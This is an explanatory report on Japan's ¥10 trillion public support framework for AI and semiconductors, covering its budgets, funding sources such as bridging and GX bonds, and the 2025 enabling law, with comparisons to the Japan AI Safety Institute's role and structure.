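# Japan's ¥10 trillion AI and semiconductor support framework compared with the resources of its AI Safety Institute

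## What are the framework and the AI Safety Institute, and how does Japan budget for them?

The AI and Semiconductor Industrial Base Strengthening Framework ("the framework") is the Japanese government's plan to provide at least ¥10 trillion in public support for computer chips and artificial intelligence by fiscal 2030. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a government body that studies how to judge whether AI systems are safe and helps ministries and companies apply its findings. Japan launched both in 2024, nine months apart. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is involved in both.

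### The framework

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba announced the plan on 11 November 2024, the day the Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed him to a new term. According to the official translation of his remarks, *Press Conference by Prime Minister Ishiba* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2024), he promised more than ¥10 trillion in public support for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030, and a new support framework to attract more than ¥50 trillion of investment over ten years. The ¥10 trillion is the state's own contribution, while the ¥50 trillion also includes private investment that the government hopes companies will make.

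Ishiba presented this as regional policy. He wanted more regions to attract projects like the plant that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built in Kumamoto, in the south-west. The Star's *Japan PM pledges fresh US$65bil aid for chips, AI* (2024) described the money as separate from funds that the government had already earmarked, and reported that Industry Minister Muto had ruled out tax rises to pay for it. Much of the design was still open, and at METI's press conference the next day a reporter asked whether the support would take the form of investment, debt guarantees or something else.

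On 22 November 2024, Japan's cabinet approved a wide package of economic measures, which Prime Minister Ishiba announced the same day (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by Prime Minister Ishiba regarding Comprehensive Economic Measures*, 2024). *AI and Semiconductor Industry Strengthening Framework* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the framework as part of that package and gives its span as seven years, from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2030.

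METI's *デジタル社会の実現に向けて* (2024), a briefing on digital policy, made the case for supporting chips and AI together a month before the announcement. It argued that generative AI needs more and more computing, and therefore more electricity, so an AI industry's competitive advantage comes from low power consumption, which depends on chips. To use generative AI without relying on other countries, Japan would need both the hardware (chips and data centres) and the software at home, working as one system. METI also expected world demand for chips to triple within a decade, from ¥50 trillion to ¥150 trillion, and warned that the gains would go abroad if Japan eased off while other governments were spending heavily. Any government in a subsidy race can make that last argument, and METI stood to run the programme, so the argument is better evidence of motive than of likely returns.

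METI's 2025 review of chip policy, *半導体政策の動向*, gives a measurable target of more than ¥15 trillion in chip-related sales in 2030 by companies that produce in Japan, up from ¥5 trillion in 2020.

The emphasis has since shifted slightly. In February 2026, a new working group on AI and chips held its first meeting. Its briefing, the Cabinet Office and METI's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), emphasises "physical AI", which perceives and acts in the real world, and AI for particular trades. The two offices thought competition was coming to depend less on who can train on the most web data and more on data and know-how from factories, hospitals and building sites, and that Japan had plenty of both. They also saw Japan's shrinking population as a reason to invest.

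### The AI Safety Institute

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. The institute grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, G7 talks on international rules for generative AI that Japan proposed in May 2023. The talks led to a common policy framework that December. According to the institute's English overview (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026), the government's Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024, an annual plan for science and technology, made J-AISI the country's central institution for AI safety.

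Its secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under METI and the Digital Agency. Around that secretariat J-AISI is a joint undertaking of 12 ministries and agencies:

- the Cabinet Office
- the Cabinet Secretariat, through its national security and cybersecurity offices
- the Digital Agency
- the National Police Agency
- METI
- the ministries for internal affairs and communications, foreign affairs, education and science, health and labour, agriculture, land and transport, and defence

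Five related bodies also take part. They are IPA itself and four research institutes: the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, the National Institute of Informatics, and RIKEN, a large institute for the natural sciences. According to the Japanese version of the overview, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), the ministries and related bodies supply committee members, lend staff to J-AISI, and let some of their people hold a second post there.

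J-AISI says its job is to support public and private efforts to use AI safely, and divides it into three roles. The first is to support the government by investigating AI safety, examining evaluation methods and drawing up standards. The second is to act as the domestic hub, gathering information on what industry and universities are doing and bringing companies and research institutes together. The third is international, which the English overview describes as building consensus and the Japanese version, more ambitiously, as leading cooperation. Much of the international work goes through a network of ten members (nine countries and the European Union) that the United States started and Britain now coordinates.

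Outsiders sometimes emphasize J-AISI's technical work more than J-AISI does. The OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026) describes it as a national hub for assessing advanced AI systems, whose activities include benchmarks and model evaluation studies. J-AISI's own list of products consists mostly of guides to evaluating systems, managing data quality, responding to incidents, and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses).

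Two committees steer the institute. A liaison council of the ministries and related bodies, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat, works out government policy on AI safety. A steering committee chaired by the institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, deals with J-AISI's own projects. Murakami is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings. Under the executive team, the institute's secretariat has three groups: strategy, evaluation and research, and security.

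### Who does what

METI runs the framework and decides which companies qualify. In November 2025, for instance, it chose Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to mass-produce cutting-edge chips in Hokkaido, for financial support under the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing. Minister Akazawa announced the choice after a review of the company's plan (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)*, 2025).

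Much of the money then passes through public agencies. METI funds industrial research, including Rapidus's, through the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO). The first item in METI's *参考資料（AI・半導体産業基盤強化フレームにおける各予算事業について）* (2026), a list of the framework's budget projects, is a NEDO-run programme for advanced communications networks and for the design and manufacture of leading-edge chips. Part of the programme is commissioned research, which the state orders and pays for. The rest is subsidy, where the company bears a share of the cost.

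IPA, the agency that houses J-AISI, began as a promoter of information technology. A 2025 law empowered it to invest in chip production, making it also a channel for state money into chips. In 2026, IPA changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency, citing its wider duties, including "supporting strategic technologies". The initials and the Japanese name stayed the same, and both English names are still in use.

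The Cabinet Office coordinates work on both AI safety and industrial support. It is responsible for J-AISI's liaison council and shares responsibility for the AI and chip working group with METI, which is considering a roadmap for public and private investment. NEDO is not one of J-AISI's related bodies.

### How to read a Japanese budget figure

Japan's fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March and is named after the year in which it starts, so a promise "by fiscal 2030" is due by the end of March 2031. Japanese documents usually number years by imperial era, so fiscal 2024 appears as Reiwa 6.

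For each fiscal year, the Diet normally passes an initial budget and later a supplementary budget, which often funds an economic package and one-off spending. Chip support long came mainly from supplementary budgets. METI's 2025 review lists what the state had set aside for advanced chip plants under a scheme that began in March 2022: ¥617 billion in fiscal 2021, ¥450 billion in 2022, ¥632.2 billion in 2023 and ¥471.4 billion in 2024, totalling about ¥2.2 trillion. This money came entirely from supplementary budgets, so none of it appears in the initial ones. From fiscal 2026 the government has been shifting support into the initial budget, so part of any increase there is money that would previously have been in a supplementary budget. Looking only at initial budgets would also understate J-AISI's funding, since its largest increase came in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025.

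Supplementary budgets can also make the same spending appear under different fiscal years. The OECD lists ¥471.4 billion for domestic chip production under fiscal 2025, while METI lists the same amount in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. These are almost certainly the same money, so adding them would count it twice. The Diet passes a supplementary budget well into the fiscal year, and much of the spending falls in the next one.

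A special account is a government account separate from the general budget, with its own revenue and debts. Support provided through a special account does not appear as chip spending in the general budget. The general budget can also transfer money into a special account, so a total that includes both the transfer and the account's spending of it counts the same money twice.

Even with the right year and the right account, four quite different numbers can go by the name of "support":

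- A multi-year pledge is a political statement of what the government intends to provide over several years. The Diet still has to vote the money.
- A yearly appropriation is what the Diet authorises in a particular budget. Companies may receive it over several years, for example when METI places it in a fund at NEDO.
- A maximum grant is the ceiling that METI sets when it approves a company's plan.
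- Money paid out is what the company has received so far.

Suppose a company wants to build a sensor factory for ¥180 billion and perhaps extend it later. The government pledges ¥100 billion for the project by fiscal 2030, and the Diet appropriates a first ¥70 billion in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2026. METI approves the company's plan and agrees to cover a third of the factory's cost, up to ¥60 billion. By the end of March 2027, the company has spent ¥36 billion on the building, and NEDO has checked the invoices and paid a third of that, ¥12 billion. A newspaper could now accurately report public support of ¥100 billion, ¥70 billion, ¥60 billion or ¥12 billion, though the first figure is more than eight times the last. If the factory costs only ¥150 billion in the end, the grant falls to ¥50 billion, and ¥20 billion of the appropriation is left over.

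METI's review lists both the ¥2.2 trillion of appropriations and the maximum grants for the plans it has approved. The first approval, in June 2022, was for TSMC's Kumamoto plant, with a maximum of ¥476 billion. Two more followed by the end of that September, with maximums of about ¥92.9 billion and ¥46.5 billion. The three total roughly ¥615 billion, just under the ¥617 billion appropriated for fiscal 2021. The grants come out of the appropriations, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice. Neither figure is the amount the companies had received. Not all of the ¥2.2 trillion belongs to the framework, because three of the four appropriations predate Ishiba's announcement and METI's list of framework projects starts with the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget.

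### Yen, dollars and pounds

The conversions here use ¥161 to the dollar and ¥210 to the pound, the rates of early December 2026. The Bank of Japan's daily exchange-rate sheet, *外国為替市況* (2026), lists a central rate of ¥160.94 to the dollar for 4 December. The pound rate follows from the European Central Bank's reference rates of 2 December, ¥175.17 and £0.83385 to the euro, as reported by Knauth (2026) in *Währung*.

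| Yen | US dollars | Pounds sterling |
|---|---|---|
| ¥100 million | $0.62 million | £0.48 million |
| ¥1 billion | $6.2 million | £4.8 million |
| ¥100 billion | $621 million | £476 million |
| ¥1 trillion | $6.2 billion | £4.8 billion |
| ¥10 trillion | $62 billion | £48 billion |

Older reports give different dollar figures for the same yen amount. The Star's figure of $65 billion for the ¥10 trillion pledge reflects the stronger yen of November 2024. Morningstar's *Dollar Loses 0.01% to 160.82 Yen* (2026) gives the dollar's range over the preceding 52 weeks as about ¥152 to ¥164. At those rates, ¥10 trillion is worth roughly $66 billion and $61 billion, respectively.

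## What does the ¥10 trillion framework promise, and how much has been budgeted?

In December 2024, METI confirmed that the ¥10 trillion framework would provide about ¥6 trillion in grants and commissioned research and ¥4 trillion or more in financial support. The figures appear in *第1回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2024), a METI briefing for an expert committee on next-generation chips, and the Cabinet Office and METI gave the same figures in February 2026. Newspapers had reported the ¥6 trillion and ¥4 trillion split before the cabinet adopted the framework on 22 November 2024, describing the ¥4 trillion as equity investments and loan guarantees. Asked about this on 19 November, Industry Minister Muto declined to discuss details until the ministries had settled them, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Muto (Excerpt)* (2024).

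The two parts cost the state very different amounts. The state does not get grant money back unless a company breaks the grant's terms. Shares it buys may gain or lose value, and a loan guarantee costs it money only if the borrower fails to repay. The framework's final cost could therefore be well below ¥10 trillion.

METI lists three conditions for support:

- The project must belong to a strategy for competing worldwide, and must help Japanese industry and regional economies more widely.
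- It must concern a product or technology that is a chokepoint in the supply chain and matters for economic security.
- Companies alone would not invest enough without a long-term financial commitment from the state.

METI intends the third condition for companies that are first to pursue cutting-edge technology with no prospect yet of production in Japan, a description that closely fits Rapidus. Outside experts are to check progress against milestones, and the government can then revise or stop its support. METI also defines the "AI" in the framework narrowly, as AI technology that companies develop and bring to market together with better chips.

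### The ¥50 trillion and the ¥160 trillion

Besides the ¥50 trillion of investment over ten years, the cabinet expects an "economic ripple effect" of about ¥160 trillion from chip production and related activity.

METI based the ¥50 trillion figure on Kyushu, the southern island where TSMC built its Kumamoto plant. It took the rise in capital investment across Kyushu that it attributes to that plant and similar projects, and applied it to the AI and chip investment it expects under the framework. In a Development Bank of Japan survey, manufacturers' investment in Kyushu grew by 0.3% in fiscal 2022 and 80.3% in fiscal 2023, when the national figure was 13.2%.

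This is weak evidence for a national forecast because it comes from one region and mostly from one exceptional year. METI's account of that year includes a 55.3% rise in investment by food manufacturers, which is hard to attribute to a chip plant. Some of the 86 companies that announced new or larger sites in Kumamoto might otherwise have built elsewhere in Japan, in which case part of Kyushu's gain came at the expense of other regions.

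The ¥160 trillion is harder to check because METI's explanation of the ¥50 trillion does not show how the larger figure was calculated. JIPDEC's *令和7年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2025), a report on its seminar about METI's digital policies, links the larger figure to chip production facilities but also gives no calculation. The wording suggests an input–output analysis, which uses a table of what each industry buys from the others to trace how spending on one product spreads through the economy. Most Japanese studies of ripple effects use this method, according to METI's *先端半導体の製造基盤整備の検証シナリオ* (2023), an evaluation of earlier chip subsidies.

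A ripple effect is a total of sales, so it counts some value more than once. If a wafer maker sells ¥20 of silicon to a chipmaker, and the chipmaker uses it to make a chip that sells for ¥100, total sales are ¥120. But the economy has produced only ¥100 of value, because the chip's price includes the silicon.

The 2023 evaluation gives an idea of how much this matters. It covered the first two plants to win approval, TSMC's in Kumamoto and a flash-memory plant in Yokkaichi, and used three models:

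| Model | Ripple effect | Effect on GDP | Jobs (cumulative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only | – | – | 36,000 |
| Input–output analysis | ¥9.2 trillion | ¥4.2 trillion | 463,000 |
| General equilibrium model | – | ¥3.1 trillion | 124,000 |

The general equilibrium model allows for labour shortages and changes in industrial structure. Input–output analysis assumes a fixed structure and unlimited supply, which makes it poorly suited to Japan, where the government cites labour shortages as a reason to invest in AI. If the ¥160 trillion shrank in the same proportions, the addition to GDP would be between ¥54 trillion and ¥73 trillion. This is only a rough guide, because the framework supports a different mix of projects.

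METI found that direct tax revenue from the two plants, about ¥600 billion, would roughly match their maximum grants. That is a better argument for the subsidies than the ripple effect. But neither figure shows whether the plants would have come without the grants, or what the same workers and money would have produced elsewhere.

### Support that came before the framework

Japan was already spending heavily on chips. METI lists ¥774.0 billion in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2021, ¥1.3036 trillion for fiscal 2022 and ¥1.9867 trillion for fiscal 2023, or about ¥4.06 trillion in all. The money went to advanced chip plants, to research, and to supplies of older chips, manufacturing equipment and materials.

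Muto said that the ¥10 trillion would come on top of these sums, which Argus Media's *Japan to offer $65bn fund for AI, semi-conductors* (2024) puts at ¥3.9 trillion. The ¥4.06 trillion total is probably higher because it counts some money twice. METI's figure for fiscal 2023 includes money left over in existing funds. METI lists ¥765.2 billion for advanced chip plants, but only ¥632.2 billion of that was newly appropriated. Subtracting the other ¥133 billion lowers the three-year total to ¥3.93 trillion.

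The Cabinet Office and METI have also published a much lower figure of about ¥1.1 trillion for fiscal 2023. That conflicts with their own list of the three main chip funds, which received ¥1.75 trillion in that year's supplementary budget, so the higher total is safer to use.

### The budgets so far

The table gives the amounts METI lists under the framework. The fiscal 2026 total comes from the Ministry of Finance's summary of the draft budget, *令和８年度予算のポイント* (2025). The fiscal 2027 request comes from Reuters, *経産省、ラピダスに財投からの追加出資と税制優遇措置を要求* (2026).

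| Budget | ¥ billion | Main items (¥ billion) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 supplementary | 1,463.0 | Chip research and AI models (991.6); chip plants (471.4) | 1,463.0 |
| Fiscal 2025 initial | 332.8 | Chip research, computing and AI models (161.7); equity for next-generation chip production (100.0); other chip research and facilities (71.1) | 1,795.8 |
| Fiscal 2025 supplementary | 252.5 | Chip research and AI models (153.7); shared facilities for chip design and manufacture (98.8) | 2,048.3 |
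| Fiscal 2026 initial | 1,239.0 | Chip research and AI models (673.8); a foundation model for robots (387.3); equity for next-generation chip production (150.0) | 3,287.3 |
| Fiscal 2027 request | about 1,400 | AI, chips and robots | not included |

METI gives a rounded total of ¥1.6 trillion for the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. That includes about ¥0.1 trillion left over in existing funds and a small amount for conventional chips. The fiscal 2026 total includes about ¥20 billion in transfers to other government accounts, which do not support any company.

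By this count, the government has budgeted ¥3.3 trillion, about a third of the ¥10 trillion, in three of the framework's seven fiscal years. At an even pace, it would have budgeted ¥4.3 trillion. Including earlier support, Japan has budgeted roughly ¥7.2 trillion for chips and related AI since fiscal 2021, but less than half of that counts towards the pledge.

The only financial support in METI's list is ¥250 billion of equity, about 6% of the ¥4 trillion pledged. Nearly all the rest, about ¥3 trillion, is grants, commissioned research and similar spending, which is about half of the ¥6 trillion pledged for that purpose. If the state kept adding ¥1.4 trillion a year in grants, it would come close to the ¥6 trillion by the end of fiscal 2028, two years early. Reaching the ¥4 trillion would still take very large guarantees or investments. Budget lines are a poor measure of guarantees, however,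 because the state can guarantee a loan without paying anything at first.

Budgeted support fell by 17% in fiscal 2026 if each supplementary budget is added to the initial budget that followed it. The initial budget alone rose from ¥332.8 billion to ¥1.239 trillion, and the OECD describes METI's annual budget for AI and chips as having nearly quadrupled. But the government passed a very large supplementary budget just before fiscal 2025 and a much smaller one before fiscal 2026. The combined total was ¥1.796 trillion for fiscal 2025 and ¥1.492 trillion for fiscal 2026. The Ministry of Finance combines the fiscal 2026 budgets in the same way and arrives at about ¥1.5 trillion. More of the funding now comes from the initial budget, which makes it more regular, and companies planning a factory may value that.

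The fiscal 2027 request is not directly comparable with the earlier rows because it includes robots, and some of that money may fall outside the framework. METI made the request in August 2026 under a new investment category with no fixed ceiling, and the Ministry of Finance may cut it. According to Reuters, METI separately asked for ¥150 billion from the Fiscal Investment and Loan Program to buy more shares in Rapidus. METI also made some economic security requests without naming an amount.

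### How much goes to chips and how much to AI

METI's largest budget line pays for both. Officially it develops "post-5G" communications systems, but it covers next-generation chips, computing power and AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses. Sorting the ¥3.3 trillion by budget line therefore leaves a large mixed category:

| Purpose | ¥ billion | Share |
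|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | 898 | 27% |
| AI models | 387 | 12% |
| Chips and AI in one budget line | 1,981 | 60% |
| Transfers and other costs | 21 | 1% |

Most of the mixed money appears to go to chips. The Ministry of Finance describes the fiscal 2026 portion, ¥673.8 billion, simply as support for research on next-generation chips and the like. For the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, the Cabinet Office and METI count only ¥165.3 billion of AI spending across all ministries, while the mixed line alone received ¥991.6 billion. Their count may be too low because it leaves out programmes whose AI share they could not isolate. Even if AI received all of that ¥165.3 billion and all the mixed money for fiscal 2025, its share of the framework would be only about 26%, so chips probably receive around three-quarters or more.

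The government's wider AI budget overlaps with the framework. AI spending in initial budgets across all ministries stayed between ¥100 billion and ¥120 billion a year from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2024, then rose to ¥196.9 billion in fiscal 2025 and ¥502.7 billion in the draft for fiscal 2026. More than three-quarters of the fiscal 2026 amount is the ¥387.3 billion for a foundation model for robots, which also counts towards the framework. JST's *Two working groups hold inaugural meetings* (2026) reports that the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, has spoken of investing over ¥1 trillion in AI "in the near future". That sum cannot simply be added to the ¥10 trillion either.

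Much of the state's money for AI computing predates the framework. METI wants Japan to have 60 exaflops (60 billion billion calculations per second) open to a wide range of AI developers by March 2028. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2023 provided ¥40 billion to expand ABCI, a public AI supercomputer, and ¥116.6 billion for a further 53 exaflops. The OECD's list of the framework's beneficiaries includes five companies that received ¥72.5 billion for AI supercomputers, but those grants probably came from the earlier budgets. The framework can still pay for computing, which the Cabinet Office and METI name as one use of its ¥4 trillion in financial support.

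METI's list of framework projects does not include J-AISI. In its December 2024 briefing, METI named the institute as the core of its efforts to make AI safer, but the institute's funding comes from outside the framework.

### GENIAC and Japan's foundation models

METI's main programme for Japanese AI developers is GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which began in February 2024, nine months before the framework. METI does not list it separately among the framework's projects, but includes support for computing and foundation models under the post-5G programme.

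According to METI's *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の現状と今後* (2024), the ministry chose ten developers for GENIAC's first round, which ran until August 2024. It bought computing power in bulk and subsidised their use of it. The programme also connects developers with companies that hold useful data, and runs events where they share what they have learned.

The Cabinet Office and METI set out the terms in 2026. The state pays half the cost for large companies and two-thirds for smaller companies and start-ups, with no upper limit. Support for computing lasts six months, and support for data projects normally lasts one year and at most two. Support for robot models, a newer category, lasts up to three years and also covers machinery and staff.

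The two offices list among GENIAC's results a model with 100 billion parameters that its developer built from scratch and that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. Parameters are the values a model learns in training. Another developer spent less than ¥100 million on two smaller models that beat GPT-4. These results are respectable for the money, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4 from 2023, and the leading models have advanced a long way since. Other projects focus on more specialised models, such as those for self-driving cars, drug discovery and simultaneous interpreting.

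The new foundation model for robots is a much bigger project. NEDO will commission it, with ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026 alone. The multimodal model is to handle images, sound, video and sensor readings as well as text. The first goal is only to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use. The developers are then to extend it step by step towards controlling robots, factories and vehicles. METI will reset the performance targets each year, using the measures then standard worldwide.

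The case for the project rests on Japan's factory data, which the Cabinet Office and METI see as one of the country's strengths. They argue that Japan needs a model that companies can safely trust with this data. If they are right, a domestic model could be useful without being the best in the world.

The main risk is that general-purpose models improve so fast that specialised ones lose their advantage. The two offices acknowledge that this could happen, but took some comfort from forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In December 2025, the group had pushed back its expected date for AI that surpasses humans from about 2027 to the early 2030s. It has since reversed course. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If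 they are right, Japan may have little time to build up an advantage in specialised models.

### The investment roadmap of June 2026

Ishiba's successor as prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, put AI and chips among 17 fields in a new growth strategy, with a roadmap for public and private investment planned for each. The Cabinet Office and METI say each roadmap must include a goal, the areas where Japan can win, the amount and timing of investment, the estimated effect on the economy, and the policies needed. The policies can include multi-year budget commitments and tax breaks. The government published first drafts in early March 2026, according to METI's *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の今後の方向性について* (2026).

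*Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* (Yu, 2026) reported in June that the resulting total was ¥370 trillion, including ¥101.6 trillion for AI and chips. The ¥101.6 trillion combines public and private investment, so it should be compared with the framework's ¥50 trillion, not its ¥10 trillion of public support. It is about twice the ¥50 trillion, though the two figures may cover different periods. They also overlap, since a chip plant that a company builds in 2028 with the framework's help could count towards both.

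The roadmap itself does not commit the state to more than the ¥10 trillion. It will affect public spending through yearly budgets, starting with fiscal 2027, for which METI has requested about ¥1.4 trillion.

JEITA's *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026), a set of proposals from the electronics industry's association, expects the government to aim for ¥40 trillion in chip sales in 2040, after the existing target of ¥15 trillion in 2030. The 2030 target would triple sales, but METI expected world demand to triple as well, so meeting it would only have kept Japan's share at about a tenth. JEITA now expects the world market to reach $1 trillion in 2026, four years earlier than first forecast. If the market keeps growing, Japan could meet its 2030 target and still lose share.

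## Where does the money come from?

The framework draws mainly on income from state-owned shares, money left over from older subsidy programmes, and future charges on carbon emissions. Much of this money will arrive years after the companies need it, so the government is borrowing in the meantime. In the fiscal 2026 budget, a new type of bond provides ¥787.2 billion of the ¥1.239 trillion for chips and AI, according to the Ministry of Finance.

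### What "no deficit bonds" rules out

When Ishiba announced the framework, he said the government would not issue deficit bonds to pay for it. In Japan, this term covers only bonds issued under a special law that lets the government borrow for expenses such as pensions and salaries. Without such a law, Article 4 of the Public Finance Act allows borrowing only for public works, equity investments and loans. The current special law covered fiscal 2021 to 2025, and an amendment on the Ministry of Finance's website renews it for fiscal 2026 to 2030.

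Ishiba's promise ruled out ordinary deficit bonds, but not other borrowing. The 2025 law that finances the framework creates a separate bond, which also needs an exemption from Article 4, according to METI's outline of the law (2025). Ordinary deficit bonds are repaid from general tax revenue, whereas the law names the income that will repay the new bonds and sets a deadline of the end of fiscal 2050. METI's one-page summary of the bill calls the new bonds "bridging bonds".

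So the promise was accurate, but the plan could still add to the national debt. Naming a source of repayment does not make the money free. If the government uses ¥100 of dividends to repay a chip bond, it cannot spend that ¥100 on something else, and may have to issue more ordinary debt instead.

### What the 2025 law changed

The cabinet approved the bill on 7 February 2025 and sent it to the Diet (METI, *Cabinet Decision on the Bill for the Act for Partially Amending*, 2025). The bill amended two laws, on the promotion of information processing and on the state's special accounts. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act for Partially Amending the Act on Facilitation* lists making public support more predictable for companies as one of the bill's aims. The Diet passed the bill that April as Act No. 30 of 2025, and METI's outline of the implementing order gives 4 August as the date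 it took effect.

The government may issue the bonds from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2030, up to a limit that the Diet sets in each year's budget. They can pay for advanced chip plants, chip research, powerful computers and the development of AI foundation models. The government may replace a maturing bond with a new one, but the 2050 deadline also applies to the replacement.

The money passes through a new account for advanced semiconductors and AI, inside the special account for energy policy. METI's reason for putting it there is that better chips save energy. According to METI's December 2024 briefing, the processor in a 2023 iPhone uses about a fortieth of the electricity of the one in a 2011 iPhone for the same amount of computing. But the briefing also forecasts that total electricity demand will rise, because people will use so much more computing. The arrangement is also practical because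 the energy special account already handled the government's green bonds.

**IPA's new powers.** The law allows the agency that houses J-AISI to act as an investor in chip production. For a company that METI has selected, IPA can:

- buy shares, or contribute buildings and equipment in exchange for shares
- make subordinated loans, which the company repays only after its other debts, or buy bonds on the same terms
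- guarantee the company's bonds and bank loans
- pay part of the interest that the company owes its banks

IPA can also guarantee borrowing by data-centre operators that want to install powerful computers. The law does not offer these operators the equity investment, subordinated loans or interest payments available to a selected chip company.

METI first designates a type of chip, which it may do only if the chip can process extremely large amounts of data at extremely high speed and Japan lacks, and risks continuing to lack, stable production and supply of it. METI then invites applications for at least a month, checks each company's plan and technical ability, and picks the best candidate. According to METI's comparison of the old and new legal text, which reproduces the bill as submitted, METI can cancel the selection if the company departs from its plan. A company that fails to report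 to METI, or reports falsely, also faces a fine of up to ¥300,000, but losing further support is the only serious threat to a company receiving hundreds of billions of yen.

IPA's discretion is also limited. METI must approve IPA's criteria for investments and guarantees after consulting the finance minister, and can tell IPA to take particular measures. IPA may also borrow for these operations from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2032, two years beyond the end of the framework, and the government may guarantee that debt up to a limit set by the Diet.

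The bill requires IPA to keep separate books for its chip and data-centre support, so J-AISI, though part of IPA, gains nothing automatically when IPA receives money to buy shares in chip companies. METI's budget for fiscal 2026 gives IPA an operating grant of ¥7.8 billion for its regular work and ¥150 billion to invest in next-generation chip production.

### The sources behind the ¥10 trillion

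In December 2024, METI divided the ¥6 trillion for grants and commissioned research into three blocks:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Transfers from the FILP investment account, with bridging bonds until the money arrives | about ¥2.2 trillion |
| Money returned from METI's older funds, unspent money in chip funds, and the sale of shares in the Shoko Chukin bank | about ¥1.6 trillion |
| GX bonds and similar sources, and more money returned from older funds | about ¥2.2 trillion |

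The ¥4 trillion or more in financial support is to come from FILP investments, GX bonds and other sources. METI gave no breakdown of that amount.

**The FILP investment account.** The Fiscal Investment and Loan Program (FILP) is Japan's budget for loans and investments that the state expects to get back. Its investment account holds state-owned shares, including stakes in the telecoms company NTT and Japan Tobacco. The Ministry of Finance expects the account to earn ¥350.8 billion in dividends in fiscal 2026. The account's total income is ¥558.5 billion, including ¥183.0 billion carried over from the year before.

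The bill limits FILP's transfers to the chip and AI account to ¥2.2 trillion, plus whatever the state earns from selling its Shoko Chukin shares. Spread evenly over the 26 fiscal years from 2025 to 2050, ¥2.2 trillion is about ¥85 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the dividends expected in fiscal 2026. That looks affordable if dividends stay near that level. But the FILP account that receives the dividends must also fund other investments, budgeted at ¥500.3 billion in fiscal 2026.

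The limit covers direct spending, bond repayments and interest, so only part of it is available for direct spending. FILP transferred ¥143.3 billion in the initial budget for fiscal 2025 and ¥57.8 billion in fiscal 2026. Repaying the bonds planned for fiscal 2026 will take another ¥787.2 billion. That leaves about ¥1.2 trillion, not counting the Shoko Chukin money, for everything else FILP is to cover, including interest. Interest on those bonds would come to about ¥315 billion if they stayed outstanding for 20 years at 2%.

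A bill that the Ministry of Finance presented in February 2025 also allows FILP's investment account to borrow on its own behalf starting in fiscal 2026, to give the account more flexibility. The fiscal 2026 budget shows no such borrowing. If the account did borrow, the state could be repaying chip bonds with money from an account that was itself in debt.

**Returned money and share sales.** METI has placed large sums in funds for multi-year programmes. When a programme needs less than expected, the fund returns the difference to the treasury, and the 2025 law lets the government redirect that money to chips and AI. This source needs no new borrowing, but it can run out. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 used about ¥1.3 trillion of returned money and ¥0.1 trillion left in chip funds. If all of that belongs to the ¥1.6 trillion block, only about ¥0.2 trillion remains, including the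 proceeds of the Shoko Chukin sale.

**GX bonds.** GX stands for "green transformation", the government's programme for cutting carbon emissions while expanding industry. Under a 2023 law, the government plans to issue about ¥20 trillion of GX bonds over ten years and repay them by fiscal 2050 from carbon pricing. Fossil fuel importers are due to start paying a levy in fiscal 2028, and power companies are due to start buying emission allowances at auction in fiscal 2033. Only part of the ¥20 trillion can go to chips and AI, because it funds the whole GX programme.

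GX funding for chips and AI is growing quickly. METI's budget papers show about ¥0.2 trillion in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, ¥179.7 billion in the initial budget for fiscal 2025, ¥80.2 billion in that year's supplementary budget and ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026. The total is about ¥0.85 trillion.

The whole fiscal 2026 amount is for the foundation model for robots. That amount is 37% of the ¥1.048 trillion of GX bonds in the year's budget, and more than three times the next-largest item in METI's GX list, ¥122.0 billion for new types of nuclear reactor. People who buy fossil fuels in Japan in the 2030s will therefore help pay for the model.

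The table shows how the chip and AI account's income has changed. The fiscal 2025 figures are derived from the changes the Ministry of Finance reports, and their total matches the spending METI lists for the account.

| Income (¥ billion) | Fiscal 2025, initial | Fiscal 2026, initial |
|---|---|---|
| New chip and AI bonds | 0 | 787.2 |
| Transfer from the energy supply and demand account (mostly GX bonds) | 189.5 | 394.0 |
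| Transfer from the FILP investment account | 143.3 | 57.8 |
| Total | 332.8 | 1,239.0 |

In fiscal 2024 and 2025, the government mostly used money it already had or could raise through GX bonds. Bridging bonds began only in fiscal 2026, when they became the largest source. Borrowing, including the GX bonds, covers about 95% of the account's income that year.

### Following ¥100 from the bond sale to repayment

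Suppose the government sells a ¥100 bridging bond in fiscal 2030, at 2% interest, to pay for a grant.

1. An investor, such as a bank or a pension fund, pays ¥100 to the government. The money goes into the chip and AI account.
2. METI passes the ¥100 to NEDO, which pays it to a chip company as the company carries out its project.
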